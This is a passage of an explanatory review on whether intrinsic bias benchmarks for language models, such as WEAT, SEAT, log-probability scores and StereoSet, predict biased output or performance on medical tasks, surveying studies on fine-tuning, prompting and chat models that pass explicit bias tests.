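# Do intrinsic bias benchmarks for language models predict bias or performance on medical tasks?

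## What intrinsic and downstream bias tests measure

A bias benchmark is a standard test of whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, treats social groups differently. An intrinsic bias test measures the associations between social groups and other concepts inside a model, such as how strongly it links Black people with sickle cell anaemia or women with depression, without giving the model a practical task. A downstream bias test, which many papers call extrinsic, measures how a model's output or accuracy on a practical task differs between groups, for example whether it recommends the same painkiller to a man and a woman with the same injury. Hospitals care about the practical task, but intrinsic tests are popular because they need little more than lists of words, while downstream tests need clinical cases or patient records. Researchers disagree about how far an intrinsic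 score can substitute for a downstream result, partly because of what each test computes.

### Language models in brief

A language model assigns probabilities to words. Given "The patient was diagnosed with", it assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Models in the BERT family, which appear in much of the research on bias, fill in a blank within a sentence using the words on both sides. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed embedding. BERT and its successors compute a new embedding each time a word appears, based on its context, so "bark" gets different embeddings when it refers to a dog and to a tree.

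Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict words across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as predicting from nurses' notes whether a patient will die in hospital. A medically adapted model is a general model that developers have trained further on biomedical or clinical text. Prompting means giving the model a written instruction to respond to, without changing the model itself. Pretraining text reflects the habits and prejudices of the people who wrote it, and the bias transfer hypothesis is that associations learned in pretraining carry over into whatever task the model does later.

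### Distances between embeddings: WEAT and SEAT

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which is adapted from the Implicit Association Test. In the Implicit Association Test, psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories and treat faster sorting as a sign of a closer mental link. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

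The test needs four sets of words. In a medical version, X could hold terms for white people, Y terms for Black people, A diseases with no racial stereotype (Crohn's disease) and B diseases that people stereotype as Black (sickle cell anaemia). For each group term w, the tester works out how much closer it lies to the A diseases than to the B diseases:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

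The association score is then an effect size, the difference between the two groups of terms divided by the spread of all of them:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

A d of zero means no difference, a positive d here means the stereotyped pattern, and the maximum is 2. Because of the division, d reflects how cleanly the two sets of terms separate, so a tiny but consistent difference in angle can produce a large score. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.41 in GloVe embeddings for the association of European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones.

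They also found that the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in those jobs. The formula therefore picks up both prejudice and fact without separating them, which matters in medicine. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "accurate" biases, such as breast cancer lying closer to female words, from biases that conflict with known disease rates.

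WEAT works on single words, which suits fixed embeddings. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended it to models that read whole sentences by placing each word in a neutral template such as "This is ____". The resulting Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, uses the same formula as WEAT. Its results were inconsistent. Linking men with mathematics and women with art is nearly the same stereotype as linking men with science and women with art, yet in BERT the first association was highly significant (p about 0.00001) and the second was not significant (p = 0.14). May, Wang and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect the presence of bias but not its absence, so a score near zero does not show that a model is unbiased.

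Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024) built the medical version in *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models*, using sentences such as "This person has sickle cell anemia", and ran it on 15 models. On race, the basic BERT model scored 0.167 and PubMedBERT, a medically adapted BERT model, scored 0.777. BiomedGPT, also medically adapted, scored −0.805, meaning its embeddings associated Black people with the non-stereotyped diseases.

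### Filling in a blank: the log-probability score

Embedding tests never look at the words a model would produce. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed reading the model's probabilities directly. The tester writes a sentence with a group word and an attribute, blanks out the group word, and records the probability that the model gives to that word (p_target). The tester then blanks out the attribute as well and records the probability again (p_prior), which shows how likely the group word is when the model knows nothing about the attribute. The association is

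$$\log\frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

and the bias score is the difference between the associations of two groups.

The second measurement is necessary because a model may give "he" a higher probability than "she" whichever disease the sentence names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "he" a probability of 0.30 and "she" 0.20 for "____ has diabetes", and gives "he" 0.40 and "she" 0.16 when the disease is blanked out too. The association is then log(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 for "he" and log(0.20/0.16) = +0.22 for "she", so the bias score, he minus she, is −0.51. Mentioning diabetes shifts the model's prediction towards "she", although the first measurement alone would suggest an association with men.

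In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) applied this score to clinical language. They further trained SciBERT, a model first trained on scientific papers, on about two million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one American hospital. Their test sentences copied clinicians' shorthand ("this is a 50 yo ____ with a hx of heroin addiction") and covered eight topics. Before the extra training, the scores for men and women differed significantly on two topics. Afterwards they differed significantly on seven, mostly in the male direction. One of the seven was high blood pressure, which is about equally common in both sexes but was mentioned more often for men in the hospital's discharge notes.

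The blank can also stand for the disease. *Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models* (Kim, Kim and Johnson, 2023) stated the patient's race, gender or age and had models fill in the diagnosis, as in "A woman is diagnosed with ____". The prompts gave no symptoms, so any difference between groups had to come from the group word. The paper compared BERT with three medically adapted models: BioBERT, trained on biomedical papers, and ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, trained on hospital notes.

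For a White American patient, BERT's three highest-scoring diagnoses were cancer, tuberculosis and AIDS; for a Black patient they were depression, AIDS and cancer. Most of the lists were more alike than these two. BioBERT put malaria first for every group except men, presumably because of the research papers it was trained on. Kim and colleagues scored the overlap between lists from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical lists. Between genders, the overlap was 0.71 for BERT and between 0.857 and 0.909 for the medical models. Between races, it was 0.791 for BERT and about 0.68 for each of the medical models. By this measure and with these prompts, the medical models showed smaller gender differences than BERT but larger racial ones.

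In a case study of coronary artery disease, which doctors have tended to underestimate in women and younger patients, Kim and colleagues used two bias scores. One, the M-score, is the model's raw prediction score for the masked word. The other, from the CrowS-Pairs benchmark, takes two sentences that differ only in the group word and adds up the log-probabilities of the words they share. The CrowS-Pairs score linked the disease more with men and older people, while the M-score linked it more with women and younger people. The scores also disagreed on both race and gender for cardiac catheterisation, a heart procedure that Black patients and women receive less often. This may be partly because the M-score does not correct for how common the masked word is. The two scores point in opposite directions, so they cannot both predict the direction of a model's clinical bias.

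### Choosing between sentences: StereoSet

A simpler approach is to count how often a model prefers a stereotype. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains nearly 17,000 items written by crowdworkers, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless option. For "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal score is 50.

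A model that picks at random also scores 50. For this reason Nadeem and colleagues added a language modelling score (lms), the percentage of items in which a meaningful option beats the meaningless one, and combined the two:

$$\text{icat} = \text{lms} \times \frac{\min(\text{ss},\, 100-\text{ss})}{50}$$

A perfect model scores 100, a fully stereotyped model scores 0, and a random model scores 50 rather than being rated as fair.

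Xie and colleagues wrote medical items in this style, such as "The gay patient needs treatment for ____", with HIV, pneumonia and "computer" as the options. All 15 of their models scored above 50 per cent on race, with a range of 63 to 84. BiomedGPT scored 81, which is strongly stereotyped, although its SEAT score was firmly anti-stereotyped. BioGPT and BioBART show the same reversal. One likely reason is that the two tests make different comparisons. If a model assigns hypertension a higher probability than scoliosis for every patient, it will also assign a higher probability to the "stereotyped" sentence about a Black patient, even if it treats Black and white patients the same. SEAT compares the groups with each other, so it doesn't have this fault, but it does have the faults that May and colleagues found.

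### Two downstream tests

Downstream testers give the model a job and look at the results by group. Recall is the share of people with a condition whom the model correctly flags. With TP for the patients it catches and FN for those it misses, the recall gap between two groups is

$$\frac{TP_1}{TP_1+FN_1} - \frac{TP_2}{TP_2+FN_2}$$

If a model detects pneumonia in 80 of 100 men who have it and 70 of 100 women who have it, the recall gap is 0.10. A recall gap is one kind of performance gap, which is a difference between groups in any measure of correctness. Other kinds compare specificity (the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears) or precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right). Zhang and colleagues prioritised recall because a diagnostic tool does more harm by missing illness than by raising a false alarm. They built classifiers on their clinical BERT for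 57 yes-or-no tasks, including predicting death in hospital and identifying diabetes. They found significant recall gaps between men and women in 13 tasks, eight of which favoured men.

Recall for each group is measured on different patients, and the groups may not be equally easy to diagnose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women in their data may have had more complicated combinations of illness, which would lower recall for women even if the model were unbiased.

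The counterfactual swap gets round this by keeping the case and changing only the patient's stated group. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) gives the design as a formula,

$$x_{ij} = x_i \oplus c_j$$

where x_i is a written case, c_j is a single phrase such as "Requires interpreter at triage", and ⊕ means that the tester appends the phrase to the case. Symptoms and vital signs stay fixed. In this design the comparison is with the bare case, so some of the change in the answer could come from adding any phrase whatever.

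Swapping one group for another avoids that problem. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests 24 model configurations on the same case under eight identities, four races by two sexes, and compares each version with the White male one. In one condition, only the patient's name suggests race and sex. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to male and, as a control, also changes Keisha to Aaliyah, another Black woman's name. Race and sex stay the same in the control, so any change in the answer gives an idea of how sensitive the model is to irrelevant details. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changes only the pronouns, with about 23,000 items for each of "he", "she" and "they", and measures whether GPT-4.1's reasoning stays similar.

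Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of bias. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) therefore runs every case ten times at each of three randomness settings. Clinicians wrote the cases so that the patient's sex should make no difference to the diagnosis. Any swap test needs cases like this before a changed answer counts as bias, because in much of medicine disease rates differ between groups and should affect the diagnosis.

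### Where the border has blurred

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic tests was clear with word2vec, when researchers measured either the embeddings or an application that used them. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, describe how it gradually became unclear. Tests like StereoSet are usually called intrinsic, but they measure word probabilities, which the model also uses to generate text. Someone who had a model complete "The accountant is" thousands of times and counted the male and female words would get the same number as someone who read off the probabilities. Other researchers called everything before fine-tuning intrinsic and everything after it extrinsic. That definition is little help with chat models, which people often use with only a prompt.

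A word-association task for a chat model ("name a disease for this patient: Black, male") therefore technically counts as output, but a clinician would not ask for it. Lum and colleagues prefer to place tests on a scale of realism, according to how closely the task resembles actual use and how directly a biased answer would hurt someone. For medical purposes, the practical-task definition captures most of this scale. A prompted word association is still an intrinsic test because it involves no clinical job, while swapping the patient's demographics in a triage case is a downstream test. Some tests, such as exam-style questions that no patient ever asked, fall in between.

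### Three meanings of "predict"

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome people use it to represent. A paper's claim that intrinsic scores do or do not predict downstream bias may mean any of three things.

To compare across models, a researcher ranks several models by intrinsic score and again by downstream bias, then computes the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two orderings agree. This comparison is the relevant one for a hospital choosing which model to buy. Lum and colleagues compared seven models this way, using bedtime stories, user profiles and English lessons as the practical tasks. Samples this small are a recurring problem. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual significance test, so a study could easily miss a moderate relationship.

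*Across cases within one model.* These tests check whether a model's output is most skewed on the topics where its associations are strongest. If it is, a developer could use the associations to decide which topics to check for bias. Kurita and colleagues tested this with a BERT-based system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The more strongly a passage's topic leaned male by their score, the more often the system failed to connect "she" with anyone. They describe the relationship as high, but the rank correlation was 0.207, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the rankings. The p-value was tiny because there were many passages.

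In an intervention test, researchers change the intrinsic score on purpose and check whether downstream bias changes too. This test is the one that matters for debiasing, which is any change to a model, its training or its prompt that is meant to lower a bias score. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) lowered and raised the WEAT scores of word embeddings, and after each change remeasured the gaps in precision and recall on tasks such as detecting hate speech.

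A benchmark can be predictive in one sense without being predictive in the others. Xie and colleagues found that larger models tend to have higher intrinsic scores than smaller ones in the same family. If larger models also gave more biased clinical answers for some unrelated reason, the two measures would correlate across models, but lowering a model's intrinsic score would not make its clinical answers less biased. Conversely, associations might shape the answers within each model, but differences in later training could keep intrinsic scores from predicting which models give more biased answers.

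### Biased output and accuracy

A benchmark score might be meant to predict biased output or poor accuracy. These are different failings, and the downstream tests do not cover both equally. A swap test needs no correct answer, so a model that gives every patient the same wrong diagnosis passes it. The recall gap uses correct answers, but it measures only the difference between two groups' results. Zhang and colleagues object to the specificity gap because a useless classifier that labels everyone healthy would score a perfect zero. The same classifier also has a recall gap of zero, since it misses every sick patient in both groups. Overall accuracy has the opposite problem, because a high average can hide poor results for one group.

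Some studies that seem to connect intrinsic and downstream bias measure only accuracy on downstream tasks. After debiasing their medical models, Xie and colleagues tested how well the models still answered biomedical questions and identified the names of drugs and diseases. These tests show how debiasing affects performance, but they don't compare patient groups, so they can't show whether anyone's treatment would become fairer.

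It is also unclear whether higher bias scores should go with lower or higher accuracy. Bias might make a model less accurate on medical tasks, but training on more medical text can teach a model more associations of every kind, including true ones about who gets which disease. In Xie and colleagues' data, PubMedBERT had higher racial scores than the larger general BERT on both tests. A model with a high association score could therefore answer medical questions more accurately overall but less equally across groups.

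## The case that intrinsic scores are unrelated to clinical use

Sceptics argue that intrinsic tests measure a model in a form that nobody uses. Before a model reaches a hospital, developers fine-tune it or write prompts for it, and its input is then whole case notes rather than the short sentences used in intrinsic tests. Any of these changes could weaken, mask or reverse an association. On this view, a hospital learns little about its triage tool from how strongly the underlying model links Black people with sickle cell anaemia. The best-known evidence comes from general language research published between 2020 and 2024, on tasks such as detecting hate speech, guessing people's occupations and writing stories. None of the main studies tested a medical task, so their results apply to medicine only by inference.

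### Raising and lowering the bias of word embeddings

Researchers came to treat WEAT as a predictor of bias in applications, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no study that had tested this. They counted 34 papers at major conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT.

To check it, they trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's embedding partly from fragments of its spelling. They then raised or lowered the bias in two ways. They removed up to 5 per cent of the training text, dropping stereotyped sentences to lower the bias or anti-stereotyped ones to raise it. They also adjusted finished embeddings, for example by moving "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together. They measured the precision and recall gaps in applications trained on the altered embeddings. These were an English coreference resolution system, which works out whom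 a pronoun refers to, and hate-speech detectors in English and Spanish.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no consistent relationship between WEAT and performance gaps across hundreds of trained models. In coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps when the embeddings came from word2vec, and none when they came from fastText. In English hate speech detection, the recall gap rose with WEAT when the researchers adjusted finished embeddings and fell with WEAT when they edited the training text, so the two trends cancelled out. Lowering WEAT could therefore make a detector more or less fair, depending on the method. The Spanish detectors showed no positive correlation for gender. They showed one for migrants in a single narrow combination of conditions, which the researchers attributed to noise.

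The exception in coreference suggests that intrinsic and downstream scores may correlate better when both tests measure the same bias. The coreference test, WinoBias, uses sentences such as "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", so it concerns gender and jobs, and the WEAT word lists for gender also contain career words. Those lists have no obvious connection with abuse aimed at women on Twitter. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) took its word lists from the downstream datasets so that both tests measured the same bias. It found moderate to high correlations with some downstream measures and little or none with others. Mismatched word lists explain some of the original null result but probably not all of it, and a developer still cannot tell in advance on which tasks scores from a matched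 list will predict bias.

### Ranking whole models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 models that are newer and more complex than word2vec and fastText, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They scored each model's bias towards every group within a domain (gender, race or religion) and took the variance of those scores, so a model that treats all groups alike gets zero. They correlated intrinsic variance with downstream variance across the models. The intrinsic tests were StereoSet, the log-probability score and CEAT, a version of WEAT for embeddings that change with context. The downstream tests measured false alarms in detecting toxic comments and hate speech, and the tone of text the models wrote.

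The correlations for CEAT and the log-probability score ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few of the positive ones were statistically significant. The log-probability score's correlation with bias in hate-speech detection was 0.73 for race and −0.38 for religion. StereoSet's correlations with stereotyping in the models' generated text were −0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion.

Cao and colleagues then looked for mismatches in their own design. CEAT had used pleasant and unpleasant words, although three of the downstream tests concerned toxic language. When they replaced those words with toxic and non-toxic ones, eight of the nine correlations rose and one stayed the same:

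| Downstream bias | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| False alarms, hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of the model's own text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

The jump to 0.91 is striking, but many of the new correlations were still not significant, and the bottom row includes only twelve models because the other seven were unsuited to generating text. Other repairs had less effect. Restricting StereoSet and the downstream test to the same racial groups moved their correlation from −0.18 to 0.08, still close to zero.

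Lum and colleagues, who take the argument furthest, call the standard benchmarks "trick tests", meaning contrived prompts that force a simplified association out of a model. Their own test of this kind measured how likely a model was to follow phrases like "accountant is" with a male or female word, for 40 occupations. For the realistic tests, they had each model write dozens of texts about each occupation, such as a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant. They scored both kinds of test with the same three formulas: distance from an even split between the sexes, overall lean towards men, and lean towards whichever sex is more common in the job.

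Pairing each of the three formulas with each of the three realistic tasks gave nine rank correlations, which averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. In all nine comparisons, the model that the short test ranked least biased of the seven was not the least biased on the realistic task. The comparison leaves out GPT-4 and Mixtral because their providers did not release the word probabilities that the short test needs.

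With only seven models, even a correlation of 0.57 is far from statistically significant. The realistic tests also failed to predict each other, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. If bias in bedtime stories doesn't predict bias in English lessons, the short test may fail to predict either for reasons that have little to do with its being intrinsic. Lum and colleagues conclude, more radically, that bias may have to be measured separately for each use. In medicine, this would count against downstream benchmarks too, because a triage audit might not predict bias in discharge summaries.

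Some researchers remain dissatisfied with short tests. *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (Jeung, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) criticizes fairness benchmarks for concentrating on simple tasks such as multiple-choice questions. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turns a multiple-choice benchmark into story prompts in English and Korean to compare the two formats in ten models.

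### Fine-tuning and the bias transfer hypothesis

Intrinsic bias can also correlate with downstream bias without causing it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it on RoBERTa, a model in the BERT family. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. One was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography, using over 400,000 biographies. The other was to flag toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and 50 terms for social groups.

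Steed and colleagues first found correlations that seemed to support the hypothesis. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa tended to classify women's biographies relatively well in the occupations it had linked with women beforehand, with a correlation of 0.43. For toxic comments, the correlation across group terms was 0.59. The researchers then altered the model before fine-tuning by debiasing its embeddings to varying degrees, adding random noise to them, or skipping pretraining.

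Downstream bias hardly changed. No matter how strongly the embeddings were debiased, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Models with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pretrained model (a correlation of 0.93). The toxicity task was a partial exception, because noise or a lack of pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay".

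Steed and colleagues attribute the original correlations to a common cause. Most nurses are women, both in the text used for pretraining and in the biographies used for fine-tuning, so a model's associations and its later errors resemble each other even if neither causes the other. In support of this, they found in a regression that a 10 per cent rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio of women's to men's correct classifications. A reduction in the model's pronoun association as large as the one debiasing had produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent. An intrinsic score could therefore help a developer find the occupations with the most biased results, even if lowering the score would not make those results less biased.

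The same paper contains evidence that the fine-tuning data are not the only cause of the bias. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men and women in each occupation, the pattern of bias stayed almost identical (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). When they removed every mention of the group terms from the toxicity data, bias fell in the model with no pretraining but persisted in the pretrained one, RoBERTa, which labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because the word was often used as an insult in its pretraining data. Some bias therefore did transfer from pretraining, and debiasing the embeddings didn't remove it. This may be partly a failure of the debiasing method, which can lower a score without changing the associations that the model uses.

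### Prompting

Most people adapt a chat model by prompting alone, so there is no fine-tuning data to override its associations. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias carries over when a model is adapted this way. They gave WinoBias sentences to two Llama 3 models, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They measured intrinsic bias from the probabilities each model assigned to the two people the pronoun might refer to, and downstream bias from its answers to the same problem posed as a multiple-choice question. They defined bias for an occupation as the difference between how often the model chose it with a male pronoun and with a female one.

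Across 40 occupations, the two measurements correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. In a separate question-answering task, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared the Mistral and Falcon models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The intrinsic biases before and after tuning correlated at 0.98 or more, so instruction tuning left the associations largely in place.

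A sceptic can answer that Sivakumar and colleagues compared two nearly identical tests, which use the same sentences and formula and differ only in how the answer is obtained. They defend this as a way to remove the mismatches that affected earlier studies, and they make no claim about causes. But a clinical task would never match an intrinsic test so closely. Lum and colleagues found no such correlation across occupations within the Llama-2 models when they compared short prompts with long texts. The simplest way to reconcile the two results is that associations carry over to tasks that resemble the test and matter less as tasks become less like it, although the two studies also used different models.

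The correlations of 0.94 also do not show which model to choose. When the four models in Sivakumar and colleagues' results are ranked by average bias, the rank correlation between intrinsic bias and bias after prompts with a few worked examples is only 0.4. The larger Llama model was the least biased on both measures, but the smaller one had the highest intrinsic bias and the second-lowest bias after prompting. Four models cannot establish a trend, but they show how a score can predict bias after prompting very well across occupations and poorly across models.

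### Reasoning steps and final answers

Many chat models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is not an intrinsic test in the sense used here, because the model produces it while doing the task. But it is much more closely connected to the answer than a word association is, so if biased reasoning failed to predict biased answers, word associations would seem unlikely to predict them either.

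Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested five small open models on BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about social groups. Some questions state the answer in the text. Others don't give enough information to answer, and the correct response is to say so. A larger Llama model judged whether each piece of the models' reasoning was biased. Across eleven kinds of bias, the correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 in every model. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that models that give biased answers do not always show biased reasoning.

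That conclusion is compatible with a fairly substantial link between biased reasoning and biased answers. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, the correlations were between about 0.30 and 0.56 in all five models. Using yes-or-no labels for both measurements also limited how high the correlations could be. In a hypothetical model with bias in 10 per cent of its reasoning and 30 per cent of its answers, the correlation would be only 0.51 even if every biased piece of reasoning led to a biased answer. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompts, the answers of all five models became less biased, so the reasoning can influence the answer.

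Another problem is that they counted every wrong answer as biased. A model that answers "not enough information" when the text identifies the culprit has made an error, but it hasn't applied a stereotype.

*Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) shows how much this kind of scoring can distort the measurement of bias. In its task, a model reads "The nurse is playing tennis" and decides whether "The woman is playing tennis" follows from it, contradicts it, or neither. The correct answer is neither. A model that assumes nurses are women will answer that the second sentence follows. Answering that it contradicts the first is also wrong, but that error goes against the stereotype. An older bias measure counted both errors as bias.

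Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained BERT models with eleven known levels of bias and tested whether downstream bias measures could recover those levels. In English, the older measure correlated with the true level at −0.26, while a measure that counted only errors matching the stereotype correlated at 0.999. The sentences were artificial, and the correlation would not be nearly perfect in ordinary data, but the comparison shows that a faulty downstream measure can completely hide a real relationship. Statistical corrections for noisy measurement would not help, because the older measure was counting the wrong thing.

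### Why an association may never reach the answer

Besides fine-tuning, sceptics can point to brittle templates as a reason why an association might not carry over. Lum and colleagues reworded their short test in ten ways, with changes as small as "accountant is" to "accountant is for", and did the same for each realistic task. The short test's results varied considerably more than those of the realistic tasks. A score that depends this much on wording is a poor basis for ranking models. For the Llama-2 models, the correlation across occupations remained low even when Lum and colleagues averaged over many templates, which is the obvious remedy.

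A test's word list can also fail to match the harm it is meant to measure. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the Spanish WEAT was a literal translation of the English one. Almost all its nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender have closer embeddings, so the test was partly measuring grammar. The medical equivalent would be to measure the link between Black patients and sickle cell anaemia when the concern is that doctors withhold painkillers from them. A developer can fix this by choosing a list that fits the harm, and results from Katô and Miyao and from Cao and colleagues suggest that this often helps.

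The last reason is that the model may not need the association to do the task. In Sivakumar and colleagues' tests on WinoBias sentences, the smaller Llama model relied on stereotypes to answer questions mainly when the pronoun could refer to either person. For those sentences, average bias was 46 percentage points in the intrinsic measurement and 49 when the model answered a question. When only one reading made sense, average bias was 28 points in the intrinsic measurement and 7 when the model answered a question.

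### Whether the gap would be wider in medicine

Even though intrinsic scores fail to predict bias in coreference or hate speech detection, they could still predict it in diagnosis. An intrinsic test built on career words has little to do with abusive tweets, but a medical one measures how a model links patients with diseases, which is much of what diagnosis involves. If tests predict better when they closely match the task, as WinoBias suggests, diagnosis might be one of the more predictable tasks.

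An intrinsic prompt such as "A woman is diagnosed with ____" contains only the patient's sex, while an emergency record may contain symptoms, vital signs, blood results and years of history. If this evidence points clearly to one diagnosis, the model's association between sex and diagnosis may have little effect, as in the unambiguous WinoBias sentences. A model could then have a high intrinsic bias score and still give the same good answer regardless of the patient's sex.

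This argument is weaker when the evidence is unclear, which tends to be when doctors most want help. Long notes also reveal a patient's group indirectly. Steed and colleagues removed pronouns from the biographies used to train their classifier, but it still treated men and women differently, probably because words like "mother" remained. A clinical note might give similar clues through a patient's name, language or insurance. These clues could produce biased answers that an intrinsic test misses, because the test uses only explicit words for the group. Long notes could therefore weaken the relationship between intrinsic scores and clinical bias by suppressing associations that the test detects and by adding bias that it misses.

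The labels in medical data may be biased too. Steed and colleagues warn that annotators' prejudices could have distorted their downstream measures, and in medicine the labels often come from doctors' past decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have coronary artery disease, and doctors recorded it in 90 of the men but only 60 of the women. A model fine-tuned on these records would learn to miss the disease more often in women, whatever associations it had learned in pretraining. If it reproduced the records perfectly, its recall measured against them would be 100 per cent for both sexes, even though it would detect the disease in 90 per cent of the men who have it and only 60 per cent of the women.

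In this example, an intrinsic test that found the model associates heart disease with men would appear to have failed because the downstream test reported no bias, but the error would be in the downstream test. The example also depends on fine-tuning. A hospital that only prompts a general chat model never trains it on local records, so the labels in those records cannot override what the model learned earlier. The counterfactual swap also avoids part of the measurement problem because it doesn't need a recorded diagnosis.

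## The case that intrinsic tests can guide improvement

Defenders of intrinsic tests can accept most of the sceptics' results, because their case doesn't depend on a single score ranking models correctly. They make three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that a model can pass output tests by refusing or hedging while its associations remain. To support this, researchers have to find a model that passes such tests, measure an association in it, and show that the association affects answers the tests didn't cover. The second is that associations carry over into biased output in some systems. Showing this requires measuring both in the same system. The third is that a correction made early in development can persist. To test this, researchers have to correct a model, train it for a new task, and compare it with an uncorrected model that had the same training.

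### Chat models that pass explicit bias tests

Companies train chat models not to voice stereotypes, so a test that openly invites stereotypes may mostly measure that training. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests and found almost no bias. On BBQ questions that didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time. It also wrote about different groups in a similar tone and treated them nearly alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

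They then gave two less obvious tests to eight chat models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and several based on Llama. In the word-association test, the model receives a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and writes one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. If N(s, X) is the number of words from list X that get label s, the score is

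$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)} - 1$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no pattern. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were arts or humanities and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When GPT-4 sorted 16 pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it assigned every pleasant word to "white" and every unpleasant word to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

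Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias on 19. In the racial tests, bias was strongest for the word "black" and weaker for African names, and there was no bias against Asian or Hispanic names. The perfect score for "black" may partly reflect the colour, which English speakers also associate with gloom.

In the second test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then decides which of two roles each should have. For example, it decides which member of a married couple should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models made significantly more stereotyped assignments than an even split would give, again on 19 of the 21 topics. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive one. The models refused about 20 per cent of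 the decisions but none of the word associations, which supports the defenders' point that refusals can hide a bias in one test but not in another.

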